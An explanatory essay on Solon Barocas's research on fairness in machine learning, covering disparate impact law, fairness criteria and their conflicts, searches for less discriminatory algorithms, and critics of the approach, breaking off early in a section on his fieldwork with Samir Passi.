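# The influence of Solon Barocas's work on fairness and measurement, and the main criticisms of it

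## Solon Barocas, his collaborators and the concepts behind his work

Solon Barocas studies fairness in machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Employers use such software to decide whom to interview, banks use it to decide who gets a loan, and many US courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Barocas writes about how those decisions can go wrong for the groups that discrimination law protects. More recently, he has also written about how to tell whether a measurement of an AI system means what people take it to mean. He has done nearly all of his best-known work with other people.

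Barocas studied international relations and media rather than computer science or law. UC Irvine's *Solon Barocas*, a profile from his student days, lists a bachelor's degree from Brown in international relations and modern culture and media, and a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics. He earned his doctorate in New York University's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, with a dissertation on the problems that data mining poses for privacy, fairness and autonomy, particularly in marketing and sales. He then held postdoctoral posts at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and at Microsoft Research before becoming an assistant professor of information science at Cornell, according to the World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas*.

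In 2014 he co-founded Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, an annual workshop that gave a scattered group of researchers somewhere to present. In 2018 he helped launch a stand-alone conference on the same themes, first called FAT* and now FAccT. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, sponsors it. Several of his most important papers appeared at the conference.

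He also wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning: Limitations and Opportunities* with the computer scientists Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. They put draft chapters online for free, years before MIT Press published the book in 2023. It covers both the statistics of fairness and US discrimination law, an unusual combination for a computer science text that reflects how Barocas's own work spans the two fields.

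Solon Barocas works at Microsoft Research's New York City lab and holds an adjunct post at Cornell, but sources differ on his exact titles. His Microsoft Research page lists him as Senior Principal Researcher and Adjunct Assistant Professor. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both list him as Principal Researcher and Adjunct Associate Professor. The senior title is probably the newer one, since an older copy of the Microsoft page lacks the word "Senior", but it is unclear which adjunct rank is current. At Microsoft he belongs to the research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and at Cornell he co-leads an initiative on AI, policy and practice.

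### Three ideas and the people behind them

The first idea is that an automated decision can discriminate without anyone intending it, because software trained on past decisions reproduces their flaws. Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued this in a 2016 law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*.

Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach then distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from members of a group. Representational harm occurs when a system's outputs lower a group's standing, for instance by stereotyping or demeaning it, even if nobody is denied a job or a loan as a result.

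The third idea is that anyone who reports a number about an AI system, such as a bias score, should argue that the number measures what it is named after. This idea is the most collaborative of the three. ML Anthology's *Barocas, Solon* lists a 2025 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper, Barocas, Abhinav Palia, Dan Vann and Wallach that applies it to security testing.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

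Disparate treatment is discrimination that rests on intent or on explicit use of a protected trait such as race or sex. An employer commits it by telling recruiters to skip female applicants, or by using software that deducts points for being a woman. The motive for using the software doesn't matter, because the scoring rule uses the trait itself. Barocas (2019), in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sums up the doctrine as "formal" and "intentional". Formal discrimination uses the trait openly, while intentional discrimination may rely on a neutral-looking criterion that an employer picks because it tracks race. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, note that deliberately using such a stand-in is still disparate treatment, but is hard to prove when the criterion looks innocent.

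Disparate impact requires no bad motive. It covers a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. Under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination, a case proceeds in three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The people challenging a practice show that it screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate than others.
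2. **Business justification.** The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer manages that, the challengers can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

A disparity alone is therefore not illegal. Barocas's slides sum up the doctrine as "unjustified" and "avoidable", and either is enough to make a disparity unlawful. Suppose a retailer ranks applicants for sales jobs with a model that predicts how much each will sell, and the model rejects far more women than men. The retailer may well show that the predictions track real sales, but it could still lose if another model predicts sales about as well and rejects fewer women. Researchers call such a model a less discriminatory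 algorithm. Finding one has become its own research subject, partly because training each additional model costs much less than devising a second written exam.

For the size of the disparity there is a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. It flags a hiring practice when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's rate. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the ratio between them is

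0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

which is below 0.8, so the rule flags the practice. With 40 women selected, the employer would have landed exactly on the line.

The rule is crude. An employer who picks five of ten men and three of ten women gets the same ratio of 0.6, though a gap of two people could easily be luck. An employer who passes 95% of men and 80% of women satisfies the rule, with a ratio of about 0.84, but rejects women at four times the rate of men. So a flag is a reason to look further, and the absence of one is little evidence that the selection process is fair.

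Software makes the rule's crudeness matter more. In an interview with ACM (2022), Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who has written several papers with Barocas, described the rule as a long-standing first filter for evidence of discrimination in past decisions. Employers can now test an algorithm against the rule before using it on anyone, and adjust the algorithm until it passes. Raghavan worried that focusing on passing draws attention away from other questions, such as how a hiring tool treats a candidate who is unlike anyone in its past data.

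### From a vague goal to a number

The law described so far applies equally to written exams, height requirements and software. With a machine-learning system, someone also has to choose what the model will predict, and this decision is easy to overlook.

The target variable is the measurable quantity a model is trained to predict, which stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. Passi and Barocas use hiring as their example. An employer wants "good" employees, and perhaps personable ones for the sales floor, but databases don't record who is personable. Sales figures are easier to get, so the employer uses those instead, and "find good employees" becomes "find the applicants with the highest predicted sales". Turning a vague goal into a prediction task in this way is called problem formulation.

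The choice of target has legal consequences. An employer who picks a target because it will keep out a protected group has committed disparate treatment. More commonly, an employer picks a target that makes business sense and happens to produce a disparity. That disparate impact was avoidable if another target would have served the business at least as well with less disparity. In either case, the finished model's code may look normal.

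Even when people agree on a model's goal, how they express it mathematically can change whom it selects. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes work by Black and colleagues on choosing taxpayers to audit. A model can predict how many dollars a person has misreported or whether the amount exceeds some threshold. Both are sensible ways to find people who underpay, but switching between them led to large changes in who was selected.

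A fairness criterion is a statistical condition on a model's outputs across groups, such as equal selection rates or equal error rates. A model can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose that, of the 200 applicants in the earlier example, exactly 50 men and 30 women would do the job well, and a perfect model selects only those 80 people. The model makes no errors about either sex, so it satisfies equal error rates, but it fails equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule flags it. Selecting 40 of each sex would make the selection rates equal but the error rates unequal, because the employer would have to turn down ten men who would have done well and hire ten women who would not.

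The example assumes that the employer can tell from its records who "would do the job well". In practice, the employer has sales totals or managers' ratings. If managers rate women lower than men for the same work, the figure of 30 partly reflects the managers' bias, and the "perfect" model has learned to reproduce their ratings.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the abstract concept it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to argue that a questionnaire score reflected something like intelligence or anxiety. The standard example in Barocas's field is arrest records. Developers of crime-prediction tools often treat arrests as a measure of crime, but an arrest also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Passi and Barocas call arrests a racially biased representation of the true incidence of crime.

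Checking such a model against more data of the same kind will not expose the problem. Developers usually test a model on data held back from training, and if the same skewed process labelled both sets, the model will score well by reproducing the incorrect labels. In his slides, Barocas makes the same point about hiring, that a model trained on tainted examples looks good by standard methods of evaluation. An employer would need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed under non-discriminatory conditions, and no employer has that data. Measurement keeps coming up in his work on fairness because a fairness criterion that relies on labels is only as good as those labels.

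### Students and co-authors

Barocas has helped train younger researchers, but his role is easy to overstate because he often co-authors papers with people whom someone else supervised.

Raghavan worked closely with Barocas, although his doctoral adviser at Cornell was the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. He had already spent a summer doing research with Kleinberg as an undergraduate, according to MIT EECS's *Algorithms and AI for a better world*. In an interview with Sally Kral for Cornell's Graduate School, he called Kleinberg the biggest reason he had chosen Cornell, and named Barocas and the sociologist Karen Levy as people whose experience he was fortunate to learn from. Raghavan's publication list has three papers with Barocas at the 2020 FAccT conference alone: one on vendors of hiring algorithms, one on the explanations that automated systems give for their decisions, and one on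 what computing can contribute to social change. Kleinberg and Levy also co-wrote two of these papers, and Selbst co-wrote the other.

Raghavan finished his doctorate in 2021, and his dissertation, *The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, won that year's ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, where he worked with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, and joined the MIT faculty in 2022. In 2023 he testified at a hearing on AI held by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. He is now an assistant professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and in October 2026 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences named him an AI2050 Early Career Fellow, according to MIT Sloan's *Manish Raghavan*.

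According to UC Irvine's *Samir Passi*, Passi first trained as an engineer, then took a research master's in science and technology studies at Maastricht and worked at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences before going to Cornell. He and Steven Jackson, also of Cornell, wrote two studies of how data scientists work before Passi and Barocas published their paper on problem formulation in 2019. That paper draws on six months of fieldwork inside a company. Passi is its first author, and Barocas's documented role is co-author.

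Passi's later work has shifted from studying the people who build models to studying those who use them. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers for Microsoft on why people accept AI output they should question. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, turned that research into design goals for product teams.

Barocas has also formally supervised students. He and Levy advised Briana Vecchione on her Cornell doctorate about identifying and reducing algorithmic discrimination, according to Facebook Research, which gave her a fellowship in 2020.

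Among Barocas's more recent junior co-authors, Benjamin Laufer has done the most to develop the legal side of the work. His curriculum vitae lists Kleinberg and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum as his doctoral advisers, a 2024 internship at Microsoft Research in New York, and Barocas as one of five references. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas published a paper in 2025 on what counts as a less discriminatory algorithm, and a follow-up with Chris Hays as first author appeared in 2026. Angelina Wang, also a junior co-author, works on machine-learning fairness and tries to ground its technical methods in their social setting. While a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, she announced that she would join Cornell's information science department, where Barocas holds an adjunct post, as an assistant professor in fall 2025.

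## Disparate impact: from a law review article to hiring and lending rules

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that a model can inherit bias from past decisions without anybody programming it in, which makes the resulting discrimination unusually hard to trace to a source or explain to a court. They were responding to advocates of data mining who claimed that software would take human bias out of decisions. They posted a draft online in August 2014, and the *California Law Review* published the article in 2016.

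Barocas and Selbst applied decades-old law when they analyzed each step of building a model under Title VII. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). Lenders have faced similar rules since the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and they were testing their scoring models for discrimination long before researchers began publishing on fairness in machine learning.

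### Where the bias gets in

Barocas and Selbst gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) a plain version of the argument in July 2015. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) described four points at which a hiring model can go wrong without anyone intending it.

The target variable in a hiring model is the employer's definition of a good employee. Barocas and Selbst argued that employers have to consider how each possible definition would affect protected groups before they build the model, because a disparity may be unavoidable afterwards.

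The training examples can also be tainted. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to reject them too. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, reviewing the draft for Jotwell in 2014, retold the case of St. George's Hospital, which trained an algorithm to imitate its staff's judgments of medical school applicants. The staff had been racist and sexist, and the algorithm agreed with them at least 90% of the time. Accurate records can also mislead, because people may perform worse in a workplace that is hostile to them. And some groups barely appear in the data. If a company has only a few older employees who excel, and their backgrounds differ from those of its younger top performers, the model will mostly learn to look for the younger group's credentials.

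Coarse features cause a different kind of error. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook capable applicants from those groups more often. More detailed data would help, but it costs more to collect than the name of a university.

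The last point concerns proxies, features that predict the outcome but also correlate with a protected trait. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that distance from home to work was among its best predictors. It dropped the feature, knowing that residential segregation links distance to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst could offer no rule for deciding when a feature is relevant enough to justify using it despite its correlation with race.

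An employer could also choose a proxy deliberately, to hide an intent to exclude people. Barocas and Selbst thought this possible but less urgent, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from hiding it this way.

### Accurate models are the harder case

An employer that has to justify a disparity must show that its selection method is related to the job. Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, it can show either that the method's results correlate significantly with important parts of job performance, or that the method measures a trait, such as honesty, and that the trait matters for the work.

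In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst sorted discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A model that is not good enough makes avoidable mistakes about a protected group because of bad labels or sparse data. In theory, a very bad model will fail the law's validity test, and challengers to a mediocre one can propose the same model with its faults repaired as a less discriminatory alternative.

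An accurate model can still produce a disparity by reflecting existing inequality. Suppose that workers with long commutes quit sooner, and that segregation has given black applicants longer commutes. The model is valid in the sense the Guidelines require. If retention matters to the business, the employer has a strong defense, even though the model carries the effects of housing discrimination into employment. Because data mining is designed to find such correlations, Barocas and Selbst concluded in the article that Title VII "would appear to bless its use".

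Barocas and Selbst also doubted that the law would catch faulty models. A model trained on biased labels passes the standard tests, so its faults may never be found. If nobody can identify the cause of a disparity, it is hard to argue that the employer refused to fix it. Many employers also buy their software from a vendor and can't alter it. A court could catch more of these models by demanding that a test measure a true minimum requirement for the job, but Barocas and Selbst thought this standard would nearly end the use of data mining in hiring.

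### Who took the argument up

Readers outside law schools noticed the draft quickly. In October 2014, the data science blog mathbabe published a post, also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which said flatly that existing law could not cope with the problem. Grimmelmann called the paper one of the most interesting discussions of algorithmic prediction he had read. The draft has since been downloaded nearly 40,000 times from SSRN, the site that hosts it. The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl chose the paper for an Institute for the Future of Work reading list, where it is described as the "classic starting point" for debates about algorithmic bias.

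Its effect on government is harder to establish. The EEOC's invitation shows that commissioners wanted to hear the argument, but the main request in the testimony, that the agency build technical expertise, repeated a 2014 White House recommendation. The strongest evidence of the article's influence is in scholarship, including work by people who disagreed with it.

### Is the approach too legalistic?

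Because their article tests a new technology against an old statute, Barocas and Selbst could be criticized for confusing the statute with the underlying problem. They anticipated some of this criticism. They traced the difficulty to a conflict within discrimination law, between the view that decision-makers should ignore traits like race (anticlassification) and the view that the law should undo the lower standing of some groups (antisubordination). A highly accurate model can satisfy the first view and still conflict with the second. In their testimony, they also pointed to remedies that don't involve models, such as better training and a family-friendly workplace, which could change who succeeds in a job and therefore what a model would predict.

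In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) nonetheless listed their article among those that had "narrowly" applied existing doctrine. She argued that courts developed disparate impact law for tests meant to measure an ability, so they ask whether the test measures that ability and whether the job needs it. A mined model consists of correlations with job performance and has no theory of ability behind it, so asking whether it correlates with job performance is circular. Kim would ask what the correlation means and whether it is causal enough to rely on in future.

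Kim also thought that the existing text of Title VII was enough for judges to act on. It makes it unlawful to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected trait. Kim read this as a direct ban on what she called classification bias, the use of sorting or scoring schemes that worsen inequality along those lines. Her diagnosis is close to Barocas and Selbst's, and she thanked both for comments. They disagree about how far the statute allows courts to address the problem, and her reading will have legal effect only if courts accept it.

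Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) cited Barocas and Selbst approvingly on the law but argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie or may not know why he chose as he did, whereas an investigator can test software by changing one feature of an application and running it again. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data. An investigator can use the trainer's records to see which outcome the developers chose to predict, which data they used and which inputs they allowed, and can then attribute a disparity to one of those choices or to inequality outside the process.

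All of this requires companies to keep the records and hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Even full records can't show how people would have performed without discrimination, which is the gap Barocas and Selbst had identified. The two positions are therefore fairly compatible, since records show the choices a developer made but help much less with bias that was in the labels from the start.

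Others want to leave the doctrine behind. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 essay that cites Barocas and Selbst repeatedly, argues that adjusting disparate impact law cannot work, because a disparity may come from a hundred features interacting and challengers must usually name the practice that caused it. He would presume discrimination whenever the "mutual information" between a model's decisions and a protected trait passes some threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For a decision D and a trait T it is

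I(D; T) = H(T) − H(T | D)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the trait, in bits, and H(T | D) is the uncertainty left once the decision is known. The test has the advantage of judging the model as a whole, but the threshold would be awkward to set. Take the earlier employer who selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and so fails the four-fifths rule. The mutual information is about 0.03 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the decisions revealed every applicant's sex. A threshold high enough to sound like proof of a proxy would miss an ordinary case of disparate impact.

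### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Barocas's later answer to the critics gives more weight to the final step in a disparate impact case, the less discriminatory alternative. It relies on model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. Two models can make the same number of errors but make them about different people.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for sales jobs, and 50 of each would meet the sales target. A retailer trains two models that each select 80 applicants. Model A relies on years of sales experience, while Model B also gives weight to customer service experience.

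| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50 | 42 |
| Women selected | 30 | 38 |
| Selected applicants who would meet the target | 64 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Applicants classified correctly | 148 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The retailer loses nothing by switching to Model B, so it is hard to call Model A's disparity necessary. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Barocas, Kim and their co-authors argued that the law should therefore expect companies to search for a model like B before deploying one like A. The proposal addresses part of Kim's earlier objection, since a correlation with job performance would no longer be enough to justify a model if another had the same correlation and a smaller disparity.

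Multiplicity helps least when the current model is very accurate, because there are fewer errors to rearrange. In the earlier example of a perfect model, only 30 of the women would meet the target. Any model that selects men and women at equal rates in that case must make at least 20 errors, so it can't be more than 90% accurate.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas worked out limits of this kind in the 2024 draft of their paper on less discriminatory algorithms. Group sizes and base rates (the share of each group with the outcome of interest) restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. A better model is nearly always easy to find in hindsight, by fitting one to people whose outcomes are already known, but that model may do no better on new applicants. Finding the best model is also computationally intractable in the worst case. And under a definition that considers only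 the company's needs, a model can qualify as less discriminatory because it narrows the gap, even if it leaves everyone worse off, including the disadvantaged group. A company might want to cite these results in its defense, but the three also found that search methods that need little computation work well in practice.

The 2026 follow-up led by Chris Hays addresses when a company may stop looking. It treats the search as repeated retraining, with chance variations producing a different model each time, and gives developers a stopping rule that bounds what they could still gain by continuing. As a simplified example, suppose a company decides in advance what improvement would count, retrains 300 times and never sees it. If the true chance of success per attempt were 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company can be fairly confident that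 the chance is below 1%. But the guarantee covers only the models that the company's own process could produce. If a retailer retrains a sales predictor 300 times, the results don't show what would happen if it predicted customer satisfaction instead.

### What lenders do in practice

Black, Bogen and colleagues, including Barocas, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) to find out how US lenders handle disparate impact. Every participant at an institution covered by the lending laws described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and nearly all said they had to test models for discrimination.

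The searches varied widely in quality. Most participants reported removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 or 2% of the best performance. The business side usually decided how much accuracy to give up, often almost none. One vendor had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score was meaningful. Another asked why lenders let a model's performance drift by several percent before retraining it, yet wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

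Fear of disparate treatment claims is another obstacle. Many lenders keep data on race and sex from the people who build models, who may learn only that a model failed and must change. One institution gave its modelers a tool that estimates bias but capped how often they could run it, because running it enough times would amount to using the demographic data. Such a cap conflicts with a method that depends on retraining a model hundreds of times and comparing the results.

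One lawyer said their institution compares a model's predicted default rates for black and white borrowers with the historical rates, and considers the fair-lending risk low if the two are similar. This account matches the problem that Barocas and Selbst described a decade earlier.

Participants said the work was driven by supervision, in which regulators routinely examine lenders whether or not anyone has complained. The same lawyer ranked avoiding "an unpleasant fair lending exam" above concerns about litigation. Title VII has no equivalent, since the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. The interviews are good evidence of what compliance staff believe motivates their employers, but weaker evidence of results for borrowers, because the researchers did not measure disparities in lending and recruited participants partly through their own professional networks.

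### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop disparate impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with built-in biases. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's long-standing reading of Title VII was constitutional.

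The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, rejects liability for disparate effects alone, on the ground that it pressures employers to make decisions by race. On this view, the law may reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer only has to show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". Almost any model that predicts something useful would pass, so the gap in the law that worried Barocas and Selbst would become the rule. The opinion also casts doubt on searches for less discriminatory algorithms. Even if the chosen model doesn't use race, the developer picks it partly for its racial effects, and a court that accepted the Office's reasoning might object to that.

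Kim, with Olatunde Johnson of Columbia, published a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality, that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the Office ignores decades of Supreme Court rulings. The statute's text favors them on liability because Congress wrote the impact standard into it. The text doesn't settle whether the current Supreme Court would find that standard constitutional, a question Crowell & Moring expects defendants to raise.

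In a similar retreat on lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As Black and colleagues note, the rule doesn't settle what the act itself prohibits, and courts have consistently read the act to cover disparate impact. But the rule does change what examiners look for, and participants said examinations had kept the work going.

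The Office's opinion binds only the executive branch. It leaves private suits and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. State protections are also changing. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and in 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189.

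Some private plaintiffs have gotten past the early stages of litigation. In 2023 a federal court in Illinois let a Fair Housing Act claim proceed that alleged State Farm's claims-processing software had a disparate impact, Swisher reports. A 2025 complaint accuses Sirius XM of screening out African American applicants with software that used zip codes and schools. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time. A federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared in 2026.

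## Formal fairness criteria and the charge that they are too narrow

Somebody has to decide which disparity to measure before a court can ask whether it was justified. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness criteria, but nobody can require all of them, because some conflict whenever the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who will reoffend. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in Group A will reoffend, against 200 in Group B. In both groups the model finds 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags really do. The rest is arithmetic:

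| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who will not | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags (80% of those who will reoffend) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (of which 80% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. It is four times as high in Group A as in Group B.

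No adjustment to the model can remove this difference and keep both 80% figures. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless people in Group B too, that would be 160 people, as many as it flags correctly, so only half of its flags in Group B would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless people in Group A, that would be 25 people. To keep 80% of its flags in Group A correct, it could then catch only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

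Kleinberg, Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved a general version of this for risk scores in 2016. Alexandra Chouldechova published a parallel result for yes-or-no predictions in 2017, which follows from a short formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and TPR is the share of reoffenders the model flags. If p differs between two groups but PPV and TPR are the same, FPR must differ unless the model makes no mistakes. Barocas wrote neither paper, though Kleinberg, Raghavan and Chouldechova have all since worked with him.

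The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) recounts the dispute. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had no new arrest within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with that label had a similar probability of reoffending. Each side used a different fairness criterion, and the score met only Northpointe's.

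By the mid-1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests already had several statistical measures of fairness and knew them to be incompatible, as Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Enough?*. That work had mostly stopped by the end of the decade, partly because nobody could agree on what made discrimination unfair.

### What the criteria leave out

One response is to choose a criterion and apply it. Several critics think this takes too much for granted, because every criterion covers only a model's inputs and outputs.

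Andrew Selbst, Barocas's co-author on the disparate impact article, made this case in 2019 with danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi. Their paper, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, is about programmers' habit of drawing a boundary around a problem and ignoring what lies outside it, which serves them well elsewhere. When the problem is fairness, the boundary excludes both the jail and the judge who reads the score. They described five traps that follow, including moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit and overlooking that the best solution may involve no technology. They warned that abstraction can make fairness methods "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided", in a passage that Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) quote in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*.

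There is some evidence for the worry about judges. Green reports that risk scores have not increased pretrial release as much as expected, largely because judges respond to them in punitive and racially biased ways. Testing the score alone would not reveal this. Selbst and his co-authors criticized the field of fair machine learning, but their criticism does not apply well to Barocas's own work, since the 2016 article began with the choice of target variable, which an employer makes before there is a model to test.

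Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, borrow their objection from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just world and judges the real one by how far it falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton think fairness researchers do the same on a small scale when they choose a parity that would hold in a fair world, measure the gap, and adjust the model to shrink it. But a judge who denies parole to everyone achieves perfect parity and wrongs many people. Parity metrics also treat gaps with different histories as the same kind of problem. At US universities, the gap between white and East Asian students arose despite discrimination against Asians, while the gap between white and black students arose because of discrimination against black people.

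Closing a gap can even hurt some of the people it should help. Lipton, Chouldechova and Julian McAuley had tested a common type of fairness method on admissions data from a graduate program in computer science. The method could not use gender when scoring applicants, so it favored those in subfields that women already chose, such as human-computer interaction. Women applying in machine learning, where they were scarce, did worse. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Barocas and Selbst only as background, but the example is relevant to the search for less discriminatory algorithms because the size of the overall gap doesn't show which women gained.

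They are also less pessimistic than most about the impossibility results. A decision-maker controls the predictions but not the history that gave the groups different rates. It is unsurprising that one actor in an unjust world cannot satisfy every parity at once, and this doesn't make fairness impossible.

Of these critics, Green comes closest to criticizing Barocas directly. He distinguishes formal fairness, which concerns whether a single decision treats like cases alike, from substantive fairness, which concerns whether the decision and its wider circumstances keep some groups subordinate to others. He lists the 2019 online draft of Barocas's textbook among works that defend formalism as a way to make trade-offs explicit. This classification is a little unfair to the book, because the published edition has a chapter on when it is legitimate to use automated decisions at all.

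Green's best argument concerns a model that makes no mistakes. In the example above, it would flag 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B, and it would meet the fairness criteria of both sides in the COMPAS dispute. If everyone flagged is jailed before trial, people in Group A are still jailed two and a half times as often. Where the difference between the groups comes from past and present discrimination, as Green argues it does for black Americans, using even a perfect model to decide whom to jail punishes people for having been discriminated against.

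Green would instead change what happens before and after the model makes its prediction. Better access to education, welfare and housing could bring the 500 down. Courts could also respond to a flag with support instead of detention, so that being one of the 500 does less harm. Some jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies, and saw no rise in reoffending. None of this refutes the theorem, because equal rates are one of its exceptions and milder consequences only lower the stakes. Green also has less to offer a judge who must decide today's cases at today's rates.

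A test from September 2026 shows how badly a fairness fix can go when an institution controls only a model's outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early-warning systems, which colleges buy to predict which students will finish their programs, so that advisers can contact those unlikely to finish. The team built a replica of such a system from 168,550 student records at one Ontario college, treated it as a vendor product whose inner workings they could not access, and applied six published fairness fixes to its predictions.

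One fix nearly closed the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified students who would succeed, but only by predicting success for almost everybody. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. Another fix brought all groups to similar rates of predicted success by flagging about half the student body. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

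Two of the fixes, as the team implemented them, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, against 76% of domestic students, and both fixes widened the gap. McConvey and colleagues describe this as favoring a group that was already advantaged. That is debatable, because even before the fixes the model missed a larger share of struggling international students than of struggling domestic students (56% against 44%). Whether a prediction of success is an advantage depends on whether being flagged as likely to struggle brings help or stigma, which a fairness criterion can't determine. The figures come from a replica at a single college, so they are weak evidence of how often real products fail this way. The team criticizes the field's after-the-fact methods and the contracts that leave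 colleges with no other option, and cites Barocas's papers in support.

### The same criticism from Barocas's own group

In 2019, Passi and Barocas published evidence of how much is decided before anyone can apply a fairness criterion. One of them had worked for six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, collecting more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

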